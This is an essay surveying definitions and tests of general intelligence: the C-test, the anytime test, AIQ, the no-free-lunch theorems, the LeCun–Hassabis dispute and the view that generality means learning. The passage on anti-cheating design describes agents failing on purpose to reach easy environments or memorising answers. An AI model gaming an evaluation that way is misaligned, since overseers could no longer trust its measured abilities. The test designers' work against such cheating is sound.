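Hernández-Orallo had helped develop a simpler test in the late 1990s, the C-test, which asks for the next letter in a sequence of known complexity. The sequence "a, d, g, j" continues with m and has a complexity of 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" continues with g and has a complexity of 12. People's results correlated highly with their results on an IQ test. This correlation did not show that the test would work for machines. As *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts, Sanghi and Dowe wrote some simple programs in 2003 that did about as well as people on ordinary IQ tests. The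 C-test also requires no planning, because the answers don't affect what comes next.

Drawing environments at random according to Legg and Hutter's weights would not make a good test either. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight, and in many simple environments the agent's actions make no difference. Because total reward is capped, most environments would also give out the bulk of it in the first few turns, so agents would have to rush.

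Their own environments give rewards between −1 and 1, balanced so that an agent acting at random earns 0 on average. The agent must always be able to affect its future rewards. They measure complexity by adding the length of the program to the logarithm of its longest response time over a set number of turns. A computer can calculate this measure, which it cannot do for K, and the measure also favours environments that respond quickly.

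The test starts at complexity 1 and gives the agent one microsecond. It selects an environment of roughly the current complexity, lets the agent act until the time runs out, and records its average reward. The complexity then rises or falls by a fraction equal to half that reward. An agent that averages 0.5 at complexity 8 moves up to 10, and one that averages −0.5 moves down to 6. The time allowed grows by half in every round. After 34 rounds, which take about two seconds altogether, the time allowed is roughly one second, which is long enough for a person to begin to take part. The final score is the average reward across all the environments.

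Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also tried to prevent cheating. An agent might fail on purpose to get back to easy environments, but the negative rewards would count against it. It might stop acting after a lucky start, but its average would then shrink towards zero. The test never uses an environment twice, so an agent cannot learn the answers by rote during the test. Developers could still store answers beforehand, though the number of possible environments would make that harder as the complexity rose.

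Hernández-Orallo and Dowe described the scores they expected from different kinds of agent, but did not run the test. Legg and Veness report on a simpler version that Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, tried on people and machines. Its environments had only three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and the locations of reward and punishment followed a fixed random path. People did no better than Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each state.

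Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suited the algorithm better than they suited people. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans would score very highly on their measure, since much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. Knowing a great deal about doors, money and other people doesn't help in a maze of nine arbitrary states. The result is therefore only weak evidence that people are poor general learners, but it suggests that some of their usual advantage comes from knowledge of the ordinary world.

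### An approximation made of random programs

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), creates environments by writing programs at random. If a coin toss decides each bit, a particular 3-bit program will come up one time in 8 and a particular 13-bit program one time in 8,192. Simple environments therefore get their extra weight without anyone having to compute K. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample.

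The programs were written in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added an instruction that produces a random symbol. On each turn, the program read the agent's actions and output an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Legg and Veness discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computing steps for a turn, including any that would never finish. They ran each remaining program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

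Legg and Veness tested six agents, five of them on 10,000 programs and the slowest on fewer. One agent acted at random. Another usually chose the action with the best average reward so far and ignored its observations. Three were increasingly sophisticated versions of Q-learning. The last, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by learning a limited model of its environment and simulating possible futures. In runs of 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the order Legg and Veness expected, from the random agent at zero to MC-AIXI at the top. All the learning agents scored lower in shorter runs, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model took longer to learn. It scored higher when it could simulate more futures before each move.

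The experiment's results were much the same when Legg and Veness varied the reference machine, either by changing the number of available symbols from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, or by swapping the order of the reward and the observation. This is mildly reassuring, but all these machines were variants of a single design. Legg and Veness call their result only one data point, though they are somewhat encouraged that BF was the first machine they tried.

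Apart from the random agent, all the agents began with no knowledge of the environments and learned by trial and error, so the ranking shows that AIQ can distinguish better learners from worse ones. Legg and Veness did not test a specialist such as Deep Blue, or an agent that had practised on BF programs beforehand, though they were willing in principle to let agents train on sample environments before such a test. An agent that had trained would start the test with some knowledge, and we could not tell from its AIQ how much of its score came from practice and how much from learning during the test.

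## Whether any intelligence is really general

Universal intelligence, the anytime test and AIQ all rest on the idea that some agents are more general than others. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argued on the podcast The Information Bottleneck in December 2025 that no intelligence is general, including ours (*EP20*, 2025). The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that the concept "makes absolutely no sense", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, while human intelligence is highly specialised and our sense of being general is "simply an illusion".

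LeCun also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which gives a fuller version of the argument. The paper draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no learner beats all others on average over all possible problems. It also argues that natural selection shaped human abilities for a narrow set of problems, mainly those of surviving in the physical world. If both are right, a machine with human-level intelligence would be specialized too, and "artificial general intelligence" would be the wrong name for it.

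*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a LessWrong post, quotes LeCun as saying that there is no such thing as AGI, but also that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent".

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered programs that search for the best of a finite number of options and learn an option's score only by trying it. They judged each program by the scores it had found after a given number of tries, ignoring computing time and repeated tries of the same option. They found that all programs do equally well on average if every possible assignment of scores to options is given equal weight. This includes a program that chooses at random and one that moves toward worse scores. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*,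 give a formula for how long the search takes. If exactly one of 99 options is right, any program needs 50 tries on average to find it.

A similar theorem covers learning from examples. Suppose each of three days is either sunny or rainy, which makes eight possible sequences, and a forecaster has seen that the first two are sunny. Two sequences remain, one ending in sun and the other in rain. If all eight were equally likely at the start, these two are equally likely now, so a forecast of sun is no better than a forecast of rain. A longer record would not help. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that, on this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies.

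Some no-free-lunch theorems, which don't involve an average, show that for every learner there is some task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) collects results of this kind for learners that look for patterns in streams of zeros and ones. For any method, the situations in which it fails are, in a certain mathematical sense, "incomparably more common" than those in which it succeeds. Whatever the real world is like, these theorems rule out a learner that can master everything learnable. But Legg and Hutter's rough definition requires success only in a wide range of environments, not all of them.

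### Real problems are not a random draw

The theorems about averages would seriously threaten the idea of general intelligence if every possible problem occurred equally often. Wolpert and Macready themselves wrote in 1997 that the problems people face are certainly not distributed that evenly. Igel and Toussaint show that when the problems in a set are equally likely, all programs perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling the scores among the options in any of those problems always produces another problem in the set.

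The problem of finding the lowest point on a map shows why real problems rarely meet this condition. Real terrain is only so steep, so neighbouring squares usually have similar heights. If someone cut up the map and shuffled the squares, mountain tops would end up beside the sea bed, and the map would no longer look like real terrain. Some search programs will therefore do better than others on real landscapes. Igel and Toussaint call this only a "Free Appetizer", since the advantage may be small.

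Knowing that some program has an advantage doesn't tell us which program has it. Wolpert (2020) makes this point in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, against critics who think the theorems don't matter because real problems are unevenly distributed. Scientists commonly choose between methods by holding back some of their data and picking the method that predicts it best. Wolpert imagines a second scientist who picks the method that predicts it worst. Without an assumption about which problems the world contains, nobody can prove that the first scientist will do better on new cases. In practice no one doubts it, but the assumption behind that confidence is very hard to write down. LeCun and his co-authors are therefore right that a learner succeeds only where its assumptions fit its problems, but they also need to show that no single set of assumptions could fit a wide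 range of problems.

A preference for simple patterns is the obvious candidate, and the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula already include it. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if simpler problems are more likely, some learner will do better than chance, though they call this particular result "extremely weak". Wolpert objects that proofs of this sort just assume a favourable distribution of problems. Evidence about the problems people actually have is therefore more useful here than another proof.

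In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel for each column, and trained an image-recognition network on the pictures. The network was designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, but the arrangement of pixels in these pictures had no meaning. It still predicted the labels well, and Goldblum and colleagues attribute nearly all of this success to its bias towards simple solutions. They found the same bias in language models. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights tended to produce simple sequences.

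These results suggest that very different subjects share enough structure for one kind of learner to work on many of them. The tables came from a public collection, so they represent problems that somebody thought worth recording, but those are the problems that matter for a useful machine. The preference for simplicity isn't enough for every problem. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the design behind most language models, fail on some simple recursive problems because they do only limited computation on each input.

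Shared structure also weakens Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that a system which divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each. This would follow if learning one task never helped with another. But they accept that training on several tasks at once can improve performance when the tasks share structure, though it harms performance when the tasks compete for the same capacity.

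### Chess and the hunter-gatherer brain

LeCun uses chess to argue that people are specialists. He said on the podcast that "we suck" at it because our brains don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. People also cannot navigate by echoes, as some animals do. The things people find easy, such as walking, are the ones their ancestors needed for survival, and people do not notice how many other things they do badly or cannot do at all.

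Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reports that Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problems it learns. But he argued that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program, so in theory they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that "were evolved for hunter gathering".

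The argument about Turing machines is the weaker part of this reply. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. By the same argument, a laptop with no software on it would also be generally intelligent, since it could run any program if it had unlimited memory, but nobody would call it that.

Hassabis's point about invention is much better because it directly answers the claim about evolution. Natural selection could not have favoured skill at aerodynamics or calculus, yet the brains it produced can learn both, so an ability that evolved for narrow purposes can have wide uses. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that these examples are biased, since we naturally think of subjects that people can master and overlook those they can't. That is a good reason to doubt that human intelligence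 covers most possible problems, but it doesn't show that people are as specialised as Deep Blue.

The example of Carlsen also conflates breadth with level. His games against computers show that people reach a fairly low level at chess, not that the range of things they can do is narrow. If anything, chess is evidence of human breadth, because Carlsen learned a game that none of his distant ancestors played.

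### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI) instead. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, so a system that could do little at first could still qualify if it learned quickly enough. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports a similar view from LeCun after he left Meta. He described intelligence as "what you do when you don't know", citing a saying based on the psychologist Jean Piaget.

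Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for SAI on three tests for definitions of AGI. The goal must be achievable, the definition must be consistent, and progress must be measurable. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable, because no system with finite resources could have strong abilities in every computable environment. They reject definitions based on human abilities as inconsistent, because those abilities aren't general. They also reject OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, because assessing it would require an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

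The complaint about Legg and Hutter is unfair because their measure is a scale with no pass mark. A system can score highly without doing well in every environment, especially since the formula gives very complex environments almost no weight.

It is also doubtful that SAI is a more modest goal than AGI. Many people would call a machine AGI if it could learn to beat humans at everything humans do. Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless present SAI as a way to embrace specialisation, and argue that we should use different AIs to fold proteins and to fold laundry. Their example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that task alone. Learning to do everything humans do is compatible with specialisation if a single adaptable learner can become many different specialists, but that learner is then general in much the sense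 that Hassabis meant.

Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that some apparently general models send each question to a specialised part of the network. Viewed from the outside, such a model is still one system that can do many kinds of task, just as a hospital offers general care by employing specialists.

The definition of SAI is also incomplete, because its range depends on which tasks count as useful. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria, but leave the choice to others. The choice also affects the measured speed of adaptation, since a system might learn new programming languages in minutes but need months to learn plumbing.

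### Generality as a matter of degree

Goldfeder and colleagues hold that a definition that covers only some tasks cannot define general intelligence. This treats "general" as all or nothing, but most words of this kind allow for degrees, as when we call a car fast even though light is faster.

*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that intelligence can be more or less general. Deep Blue could play chess but not draughts. A variant of the method behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, also broke records at chess and did very well at Atari video games, but it could not have driven to a shop to buy milk. People can do all of these things to some standard. Peregrine falcons dive at 240 miles per hour and sperm whales dive miles below the surface of the sea, but each would die in the other's environment. Humans have built machines that fly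 faster than the falcon and dive deeper than the whale.

Problems that nobody can solve do not affect such comparisons. Suppose a human can learn 900 of 1,000 tasks, and a chimpanzee can learn 90. If we add a million tasks that neither can learn, such as predicting the tosses of a fair coin, the human's share falls from 90% to about 0.09% and the chimpanzee's from 9% to about 0.009%. Both shares are tiny, as LeCun and his co-authors would expect, but the human can still learn ten times as many tasks as the chimpanzee.

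Two people can also learn the same thing in more or less general ways. In another of the website's examples, Alice learns her way around a new town by memorising the routes to her office and the shops, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never been and avoid rush-hour traffic. The website says it has no formal theory of what makes Beth's way of learning more general, and no way to count challenges and environments.

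### Measuring generality separately from capability

Hernández-Orallo, who co-designed the anytime test, has worked with other colleagues on a measure that separates an agent's generality from its capability. They sort tasks by difficulty and plot the agent's success rate at each level. *Capability* is the area under this curve. Even a weak agent is perfectly general if it succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and at none beyond it.

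Most agents have some failures at easy tasks and some successes at hard ones. The *spread* measures how far they are from the perfect pattern:

spread = √(C × (2D − C))

C is the agent's capability and D is the average difficulty of its successes. An agent that succeeds at everything up to difficulty C and nothing above it has D = C/2, so its spread is zero. *Generality* is 1 divided by the spread.

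Suppose a test covers ten subjects, with questions of every difficulty from 0 to 10. In every subject, a broad but weak system answers all the questions up to difficulty 2, half of those between 2 and 4, and none above 4. A narrow but strong system answers every question in four subjects and none in the other six, so its success rate is 40% at every level of difficulty.

| System | Capability | Average difficulty of successes | Spread | Generality |
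|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and weak | 3 | 1.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow and strong | 4 | 5 | 4.9 | 0.2 |

The narrow system is more capable, but the broad one is about five times as general. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues also found some very specialised individuals that were highly capable in real tests of people, other animals and machines. Groups with high capability were rarely less general, however, so becoming more capable does not seem to require becoming narrower.

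This method has the advantage that the tester doesn't have to divide the tasks into subjects, a choice that can change which agent looks more general. It can also be used whether intelligence is defined as learning or knowing, because the tasks can test either how well an agent learns something new or, as in these experiments, the skills it already has.

But the result still depends on the scale of difficulty and on which tasks are in the test. If the tester drops the six subjects that the narrow system cannot do, its success rate rises to 100% at every level. Its capability becomes 10, its spread falls to zero, and it counts as perfectly general, although the system hasn't changed. LeCun is right to the extent that no system is general without qualification. Anyone who says that a system can achieve goals in a "wide range" of environments needs to state which tasks the range includes, how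 much each one counts and how difficult they become.

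## The claim that generality means being able to learn

Several AI researchers hold that a general system is one that can learn tasks nobody has listed, so a large but fixed repertoire is not enough. This is one way to define generality without drawing up a list of tasks.

### Who holds the claim

Voss's 2002 wording, "the ability to learn anything", is the shortest version of the claim and the hardest to defend literally. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that can master everything learnable. The wording also sets no time limit, so it would count a machine that needed ten thousand years to learn a simple task such as making tea.

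Pei Wang, a Temple University researcher who edited a volume on AGI with Goertzel, defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, as Bennett (2025) explains in _What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_. Wang's reasoning system, NARS, is designed on the assumption that it will never have enough knowledge or computing power. It draws conclusions from incomplete evidence and revises them as more arrives. This approach is nearly the reverse of AIXI, because Wang treats intelligence as coping with the computing limits that Legg and Hutter left out of their definition.

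Steven Byrnes, who researches AGI safety at the Astera Institute, draws the sharpest contrast between learning and knowing. In July 2025, a LessWrong reader quoted his view that AGI is about facing a task one can't yet do and "being able to figure it out", not about already having many skills. Byrnes had expressed the idea earlier in *"Artificial General Intelligence"*, a short FAQ he posted on March 11, 2024. In it, he expected future AI to invent science and technology from scratch, collaborate on the scale of a civilisation, and pilot remote-controlled robots with great skill after very little practice. The robot example illustrates his view because the AI would learn the skill quickly.

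A machine of this kind could look feeble at first. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, recalls a scenario people often discussed ten or twenty years ago, in which a small team's system improves itself from "unimpressive" to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. One reader took Byrnes's idea of AGI to be mainly about such self-improvement. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that nobody would use the term "self-improvement" for a person who spends the first few months in a new job learning how to do it. He added that an AGI could work out how to design better AI, but only in the same way that it could work out how to design wind tunnels or grow tomatoes.

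Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, defines an AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist does. It must plan and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance exploring against using what it already knows. He calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more, and he intends this to cover how quickly a system adapts and how much energy it uses. The rule often can't rank two systems, because each may be able to complete a task the other can't.

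Bennett also insists on judging body and software together. A program's success depends on the hardware that runs it and the surroundings in which somebody judges the result, so he thinks it pointless to call the program alone intelligent. He calls the opposite view "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought a gland in the brain connected the mind to the body. The work he criticizes includes Legg and Hutter's formula, which treats the agent's body as part of the environment.

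Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, came to the claim through training models. In the November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that the idea of AGI had "overshot the target". He said the term began as a reaction to narrow AI, so it came to mean a machine that can do everything. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, reinforced this idea because it made models better at almost everything at once. But by that standard, he argued, "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead.

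Sutskever imagines building something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a great student who knows very little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever said yes. He and Byrnes have much the same machine in mind, but Byrnes calls it an AGI because it learns as people do, while Sutskever uses the example of people to argue that "AGI" describes the wrong thing.

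### The argument from human brains

The case for this claim starts with humans, the only clear example of general intelligence. Byrnes argues that the human brain has barely changed in 100,000 years. Nobody living on the African savannah then could drive, write software or run a bank, yet people with essentially the same brain built the global economy. An ordinary person can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, without needing a new kind of brain, whereas dozens of experts have had to spend years on data, training and new designs to teach an AI to drive. Since most human skills are much newer than the human brain, people's generality seems to come from their ability to acquire skills.

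Byrnes adds that a cheap robot can already do the laundry and make coffee if a person operates it remotely, so its body is good enough and it lacks only the intelligence to control it. This is good evidence that the software is the problem, but it doesn't show that the software lacks the ability to learn, because the operator not only learns quickly how to handle the robot but also already has years of experience with shirts and coffee cups.

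In a debate with Patel, François Chollet argued, without relying on human history, that nobody can get to general intelligence by adding up skills, because there is "an infinite space of possible skills" (summarised in JWS, 2024, *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*). He accepted that a machine could in principle memorise everything it needed in a world that never changed. But in the real world the future is unknown, so developers cannot train a machine in advance for everything it will meet.

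How much this matters in practice depends on how fast the work changes. When Patel asked whether memorisation could automate most of today's jobs, Chollet answered "potentially", provided the tasks stayed the same. Developers can release an updated model whenever the tasks change, but they would then be doing part of the adapting themselves, which Byrnes says an AGI would make unnecessary.

### What evolution supplies

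The argument from human brains assumes that people start out knowing little. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science site, gives the example of the author's four-month-old child, who will learn to speak without first requesting huge amounts of data from Wikipedia. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) compares a teenager, who learns to drive in less than 100 hours, with Waymo's driverless cars, which had logged millions of hours and were still working up to driving on motorways and in snow.

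However, a teenager who has been awake for 14 hours a day over 16 years already has about 80,000 hours of experience, much of it spent watching things move. People may not need that much experience to recognise cars. Sutskever was very excited about cars when he was five, and is fairly sure that he could already recognise them well enough to drive, though five-year-olds spend most of their time at home and see rather little of the world. He thinks there is a strong case that evolution has given people a lot of what they need for seeing, hearing and moving.

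Sutskever draws the opposite conclusion about mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people learn them quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have a better general method of learning than current machines do. The reasoning is sensible, although people can use old abilities to learn new subjects. Geometers, for example, rely on a sense of space that our ancestors needed for throwing stones and finding their way home.

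Evolution may also have supplied part of the learning method. A teenager learning to drive practices mostly without an examiner, but notices at once when a turn has gone badly. Sutskever compares this to a *value function*, the part of some AI systems that estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. He suspects that in people it depends on emotions. He recalls reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions.

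Second Thoughts also suggests that evolution may have optimised people for learning from few examples, but questions whether this is a single ability. Learning to drive, settling into a new job and spotting the trick in a hard maths problem may each require a different ability. The premise should therefore be that people are born knowing little about any particular job but with a great deal of inherited equipment for learning. This still supports the claim that human generality comes from learning, but it also means that human learning is adapted to a certain kind of world, as people's modest results in the simplified anytime test suggested.

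### What other people supply

People also learn most of what they know from one another. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that our species owes its success mainly to knowledge that builds up over generations, and that individuals without it are not very good at solving problems. One of his cases is the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia, whose leaders died in 1861 in an area where Aboriginal people had long lived well. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the local people, but they ate a local fern, nardoo, without knowing the full local method of preparing it, and grew steadily weaker.

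Byrnes attributes generality to a learning method that can do something useful with whatever information it gets. Readers of Henrich who are impressed by this evidence can reply that the method may be fairly ordinary and that the information is what is general, since a modern child receives the accumulated discoveries of a civilisation. The moon landing fits both accounts. Humans, who evolved on the savannah, solved a problem unlike anything their ancestors faced, but NASA also needed engineers who had already built rockets in wartime Germany, and it put some of them in charge.

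Byrnes answers that culture can't be the whole explanation, because people had to create it. He once imagined that if people were like the AI systems of the time, they would need angels to keep assigning them tasks and holding large projects together. No angels did this, so the first languages, tools and sciences must have come from human brains.

This argument is convincing about the species but much less so about any one person. Creating that culture took a very large number of people tens of thousands of years, and most of them added little or nothing. Crediting one brain with the global economy would repeat the mistake of calling a bacterium intelligent because bacteria live everywhere. Byrnes mostly avoids this mistake, since he writes of many copies of an AGI doing what whole societies have done. On that reading, a design is general if enough copies of it, given enough time, could work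 out everything that people have worked out. This definition is coherent, but it would be very hard to test on one machine in a laboratory.

In about 20 years, almost any child can absorb a large share of what a culture took thousands of years to discover, and could have done so just as well in another culture, while a chimpanzee raised in the same home cannot. This is evidence that individual humans have a great capacity to learn from teachers, books and imitation, but the evidence that humans can invent things from scratch comes mainly from populations. The distinction matters when people compare humans with language models, which have also benefited from other people's discoveries.

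### How good a learner has to be

Byrnes illustrates AGI with the founding of companies. In the FAQ, he imagines giving an AI some starting capital and asking it to set up a business, which it does as skilfully as the most competent human chief executive working only remotely. In this scenario, millions of copies could do the same at once for $0.10 an hour each. Elsewhere, he wrote that AI systems were not yet AGI because they were nowhere near able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

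A critic on LessWrong called this an insane standard because very few people can build a billion-dollar company, and those who do need years, so almost nobody would count as generally intelligent. Byrnes replied that he had meant it as an example, not a definition. He said he chose a task obviously out of AI's reach because some people could not imagine what would be left for AI to do once it could answer the very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering many academic subjects.

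The critic accepted that an AGI must be able to figure out things it doesn't know, but pointed out that people differ enormously in how well they do this. A genius who has had basic calculus explained to them will probably find a way to solve a differential equation, while an average person will not. Both can figure things out, but the genius is much better at it, so the critic would reserve the word "superintelligence" for machines that match the best humans. Someone else objected that most of what is interesting about humanity comes from people who can do what most people can't, and that "AGI" had meant something powerful and dangerous for 15 years before language models arrived.

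The claim that generality lies in learning doesn't settle this dispute, which is about how capable a learner must be to count as general. Byrnes has good reason to be interested in extraordinary learners, because he studies whether machines could one day run the world without us. But his argument takes ordinary people as the model of general intelligence, so a definition based on it ought to include them. Bennett's comparison with a human scientist also risks leaving out ordinary people, while Sutskever avoids the problem by not calling people AGIs.

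One participant in the discussion suggested that an AGI should be able to do every computer task as well as a median person with one month of training in it, a test most people would pass. The critic preferred to allow whatever training a person would normally need and to give the machine the same training, since nobody could know an organisation's confidential procedures on the first day. With that change, the proposal becomes a usable version of the learning claim, because it sets a level of performance and doesn't penalise a machine for what it has had no chance to learn. It still leaves open how much the machine may already know.

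### The AlphaStar argument

In November 2025 another writer used the claim to predict that AGI was far away. The writer argued that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, that AI systems learn very slowly, and that a large set of skills fixed at the end of training will therefore never amount to AGI. The writer put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than one in 1,000.

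The main example was AlphaStar, a DeepMind system for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. AlphaStar first learned to imitate a large collection of human games. It then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach Grandmaster, the game's top rank. The writer compared it with an imagined human who turns professional only at 35, after playing 16 hours a day since birth. That is about 23 years of practice, so the human would have learned more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar.

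Speed of learning also matters after training. Each region has only about 200 Grandmasters, and some top players have suggested that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because they played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. AlphaStar could win a best-of-five match in one sitting, but the writer expects that a human professional would win a best-of-100 match over a month.

Much of this is persuasive. The calculation favors AlphaStar, since it counts the player's entire childhood as StarCraft practice and leaves out only what evolution supplied. The writer is also right that having a skill usually means more than performing well on a fixed test. When people say that someone can play StarCraft, they assume that person will adapt, perhaps after losing a few rounds, to an opponent who tries something nobody has seen before. Continual learning alone would not give AlphaStar this ability, because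 a system could keep learning forever and still need thousands of years of practice for each new strategy.

The argument fails because slow training does not imply an inability to deal with anything new. AlphaStar learned a single game without any broader training to draw on, so we can infer little from its 60,000 years of training about how quickly a broadly trained system can learn something unfamiliar. A child may take years to learn to read, but can then take in a new recipe in a minute.

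The writer supported this step by claiming that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, despite having read millions of books. AI systems have since refuted that claim by proving mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. One can still hold that an AGI must learn quickly, but a system that learned slowly in training can evidently have new ideas afterwards.

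### Whether learning and knowing can be separated

In the 2024 debate, Patel lost patience with the distinction itself and accused Chollet of "semantically labeling" the same ability as skill when a person has it and as memorisation when a language model does. He also suggested that creativity might just be combining known examples in a sophisticated enough way. JWS sides with Chollet, and reads his point as being about the unpredictability of the world, not about labels. Patel is right that identical results on a test give us no reason to describe two systems differently, but the systems may still behave differently on the next task if neither has practised it.

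Sutskever illustrated this to Patel with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that current models resemble the first. Patel then asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever said only that such people have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate.

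Patel's question points to the most serious objection to the learning claim. Knowledge makes learning faster, so what looks like a talent for learning may be the result of earlier learning. An experienced pharmacist can learn how to use a new drug from a single leaflet. A bright school-leaver might need years of study first, but we wouldn't conclude from this that the pharmacist has the better brain. If capacity to learn means how quickly someone can learn a new task, it depends partly on what they can already do.

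Byrnes often uses a thought experiment to argue that language models cannot really learn after training. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) imagines developers removing all trace of linear algebra (the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices) from a model's training text. After training, they put linear algebra textbooks into the model's input and ask it tricky questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

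He reasons that nearly every sentence in such a book explains one unfamiliar concept in terms of another. A person would struggle with it for weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, and sentences that had been gibberish would start to make sense. A model's weights stay the same, so each time it produces another word, it has to make sense of the whole book again in a small, fixed number of steps. Notes to itself wouldn't help, in his view, because they are more text it doesn't understand.

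One commenter answered that a model might learn to write itself explanations that it can absorb quickly, and then build on them. The commenter also argued that AI systems may not need to learn so much on the job, even to automate AI research, because they have already learned statistics, computer science and the other subjects they require in training. Nobody had run the experiment, so the disagreement about the model remained open. But Byrnes and the commenter both treated knowledge as a condition of learning. Byrnes's student can't understand the later chapters until she has learned about matrices, and the commenter's model needs to learn little because it already knows so much.

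Another reader, responding to the FAQ, doubted the contrast and expected a gradual transition, in which language models with longer memories, more senses, robot bodies and better reasoning would come to look like a new intelligent species. In February 2026, Byrnes conceded to Liron Shapira, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, that he should not have predicted that language models would "plateau", since even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He still thought that in some respects language models would never be as powerful as a human brain, and that they struggle more the further a task is from anything in their training data.

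Learning depends on knowledge, but the two are different. AlphaStar learned an enormous amount about StarCraft from 60,000 years of play, but nothing that would help it with a card game. The pharmacist's education, by contrast, makes thousands of future leaflets easier to understand. Two systems with equally large repertoires can therefore differ greatly in what they can learn next. To compare them as learners, a tester would have to allow for what each already knew, as Chollet's measure tries to do.

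## Definitions that count what a system can already do

The main argument for defining AGI by what a system can already do is that people care about AGI mostly because of its likely effects on work, science and security, and those effects depend on the system's abilities. For example, if a machine can do a bookkeeper's work well and cheaply, the bookkeeper may lose the job whether the machine learned accounting during training or while doing the work.

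The argument applies better to machines than to people because software is easy to copy. Every new doctor has to spend years learning what older doctors already know, so how quickly people learn matters a great deal. A developer can train a medical model once, however slowly, and then run a million copies. A system with enough skills might seldom need to learn anything new. Even Chollet, who thinks generality requires learning, granted that memorisation could automate most of today's jobs if the tasks stayed the same.

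A repertoire also seems easier to measure. A tester can set a thousand tasks and count the successes without knowing anything about the machine's training, which developers often keep secret.

### Economically valuable work

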